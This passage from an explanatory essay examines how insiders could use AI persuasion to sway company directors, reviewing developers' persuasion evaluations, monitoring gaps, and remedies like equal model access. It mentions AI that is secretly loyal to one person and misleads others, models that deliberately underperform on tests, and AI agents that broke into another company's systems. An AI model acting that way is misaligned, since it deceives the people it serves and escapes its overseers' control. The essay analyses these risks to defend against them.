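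Forethought's paper describes a more extreme possibility, an AI system that is secretly loyal to one person and gives his opponents misleading advice. Davidson told AXRP that hiding such a loyalty would be very hard today because models behave too unreliably, outsiders can test them, and records of the training data might expose the plan years later. Outsiders would have more trouble finding a slant aimed at one customer, since they would never see the answers, but an engineer would still have to make the change and might leave a trace.

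As a simple precaution, the director can put the same question to assistants from two competing companies and look at where their answers differ. This won't reveal a bias that both share, but it makes it much harder for one insider to control all her advice.

### What developers test for

OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, in December 2023. Persuasion was one of the four risk categories it originally tracked. The most serious level, "Critical", was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model could probably persuade a director, but a much weaker one might be enough. If it had only a 10% chance of changing each director's vote, an insider who needed to change any one of five votes would succeed 41% of the time.

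One of OpenAI's tests compared a model's arguments with those people had posted on a Reddit debating forum. Others measured whether a model could manipulate a second AI into paying it money or saying a particular word. None involved a known official, a long record or a decision with real consequences.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Persuasion is also not among the five subjects the company named for further research, which include nuclear risks and models that deliberately underperform on tests. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics had singled out the removal.

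OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which requires something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argued that OpenAI should still track a capability as extreme as its own "Critical" level. He seems right about that level. OpenAI's reasoning is stronger for ordinary persuasion, because changing one board vote rarely causes a catastrophe, though a vote to remove a safeguard could lead to one.

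The framework's other protections also leave a gap for insiders. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, high capability in biology or cybersecurity triggers safeguards against misuse when OpenAI releases a model outside the company. For large-scale use inside the company, the cybersecurity rules probably call for safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. Neither set of safeguards covers an employee who deliberately misuses a well-behaved model.

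Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this threshold. The published study by Akbulut and colleagues shows how such testing is done. The experiment was large and careful, but its participants were members of the public, and the model had no information about them in advance.

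The same DeepMind update extended some safety reviews to large internal deployments, but for models that can do AI research, not for models that can manipulate people. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but said the company did not yet understand them well enough to make commitments.

None of these published tests measures what an insider could do to one known decision-maker. Governments haven't filled this gap either. A California law passed in September 2025 requires large AI developers to give the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the law's definition of catastrophe covers events such as mass deaths and billion-dollar losses from weapons or cyberattacks, so it would not include quietly winning over a board.

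### Logs, outside evaluators and wider access

OpenAI has greatly expanded its internal monitoring since July 2026, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discusses the risks of developing and testing models internally. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs and that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework again. By November, OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models, including every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

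*OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) describes the monitoring as a response to models that might do something dangerous, such as attack another company's computers. An executive who pastes in a director's emails and asks for a memo may not use any tools, so the promise to monitor every tool-using session doesn't necessarily cover his request. Even if the company logs it, a system built to catch a hacking model probably wouldn't flag it.

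Monitoring for improper persuasion would also be difficult. Forethought points out that some misuse is hard to distinguish from legal activities such as lobbying, and may become visible only over many sessions. It recommends that reviewers look at patterns of use alongside each person's job. Suppose employees use a model 10,000 times a month on matters involving a named director or official, and five of those uses are improper. A monitor that catches 80% of the improper uses and wrongly flags 2% of the others would raise about 204 alarms, and four of them would be correct.

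A company could avoid much of this problem by giving each director a regular summary of how executives had used internal models to prepare material about her or for her. She could judge better than any monitor whether a request was improper, and the executives would know that she would see what they had asked for. The summary would have to come from someone they couldn't fire. An executive could still use a rival's public model on his own laptop, but he would then lose the advantage of private access to a stronger model.

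Outside evaluators could measure that advantage directly. Current tests mostly measure how persuasive a model is, but the danger from an insider depends on how much better his model is than the one his target can use. Before the company releases the stronger model, an evaluator could have both models write memos to the same volunteers and compare the results. If the difference is 1 or 2 points, the board should worry more about who writes its briefing papers, but a difference of 15 points would be a strong reason to restrict internal access immediately.

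Forethought recommends sharing strategic and persuasive capabilities with the public where possible. Where it isn't, Forethought recommends giving a company's board, many of its employees, outside auditors, and legislators from several parties the same access as its executives. It also proposes that a company's AI should refuse to help executives undermine the board's ability to oversee them. That rule would be hard to apply to a memo that is persuasive but accurate, so equal access looks more useful for everyday decisions.

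Even with access to the same model, the director would still be at a disadvantage, because she works part-time, with papers the executive chose and an assistant his company built. She would also need her own staff member to run the model, the full deal documents, and some assurance from an outside evaluator that her copy gives the same answers as his.
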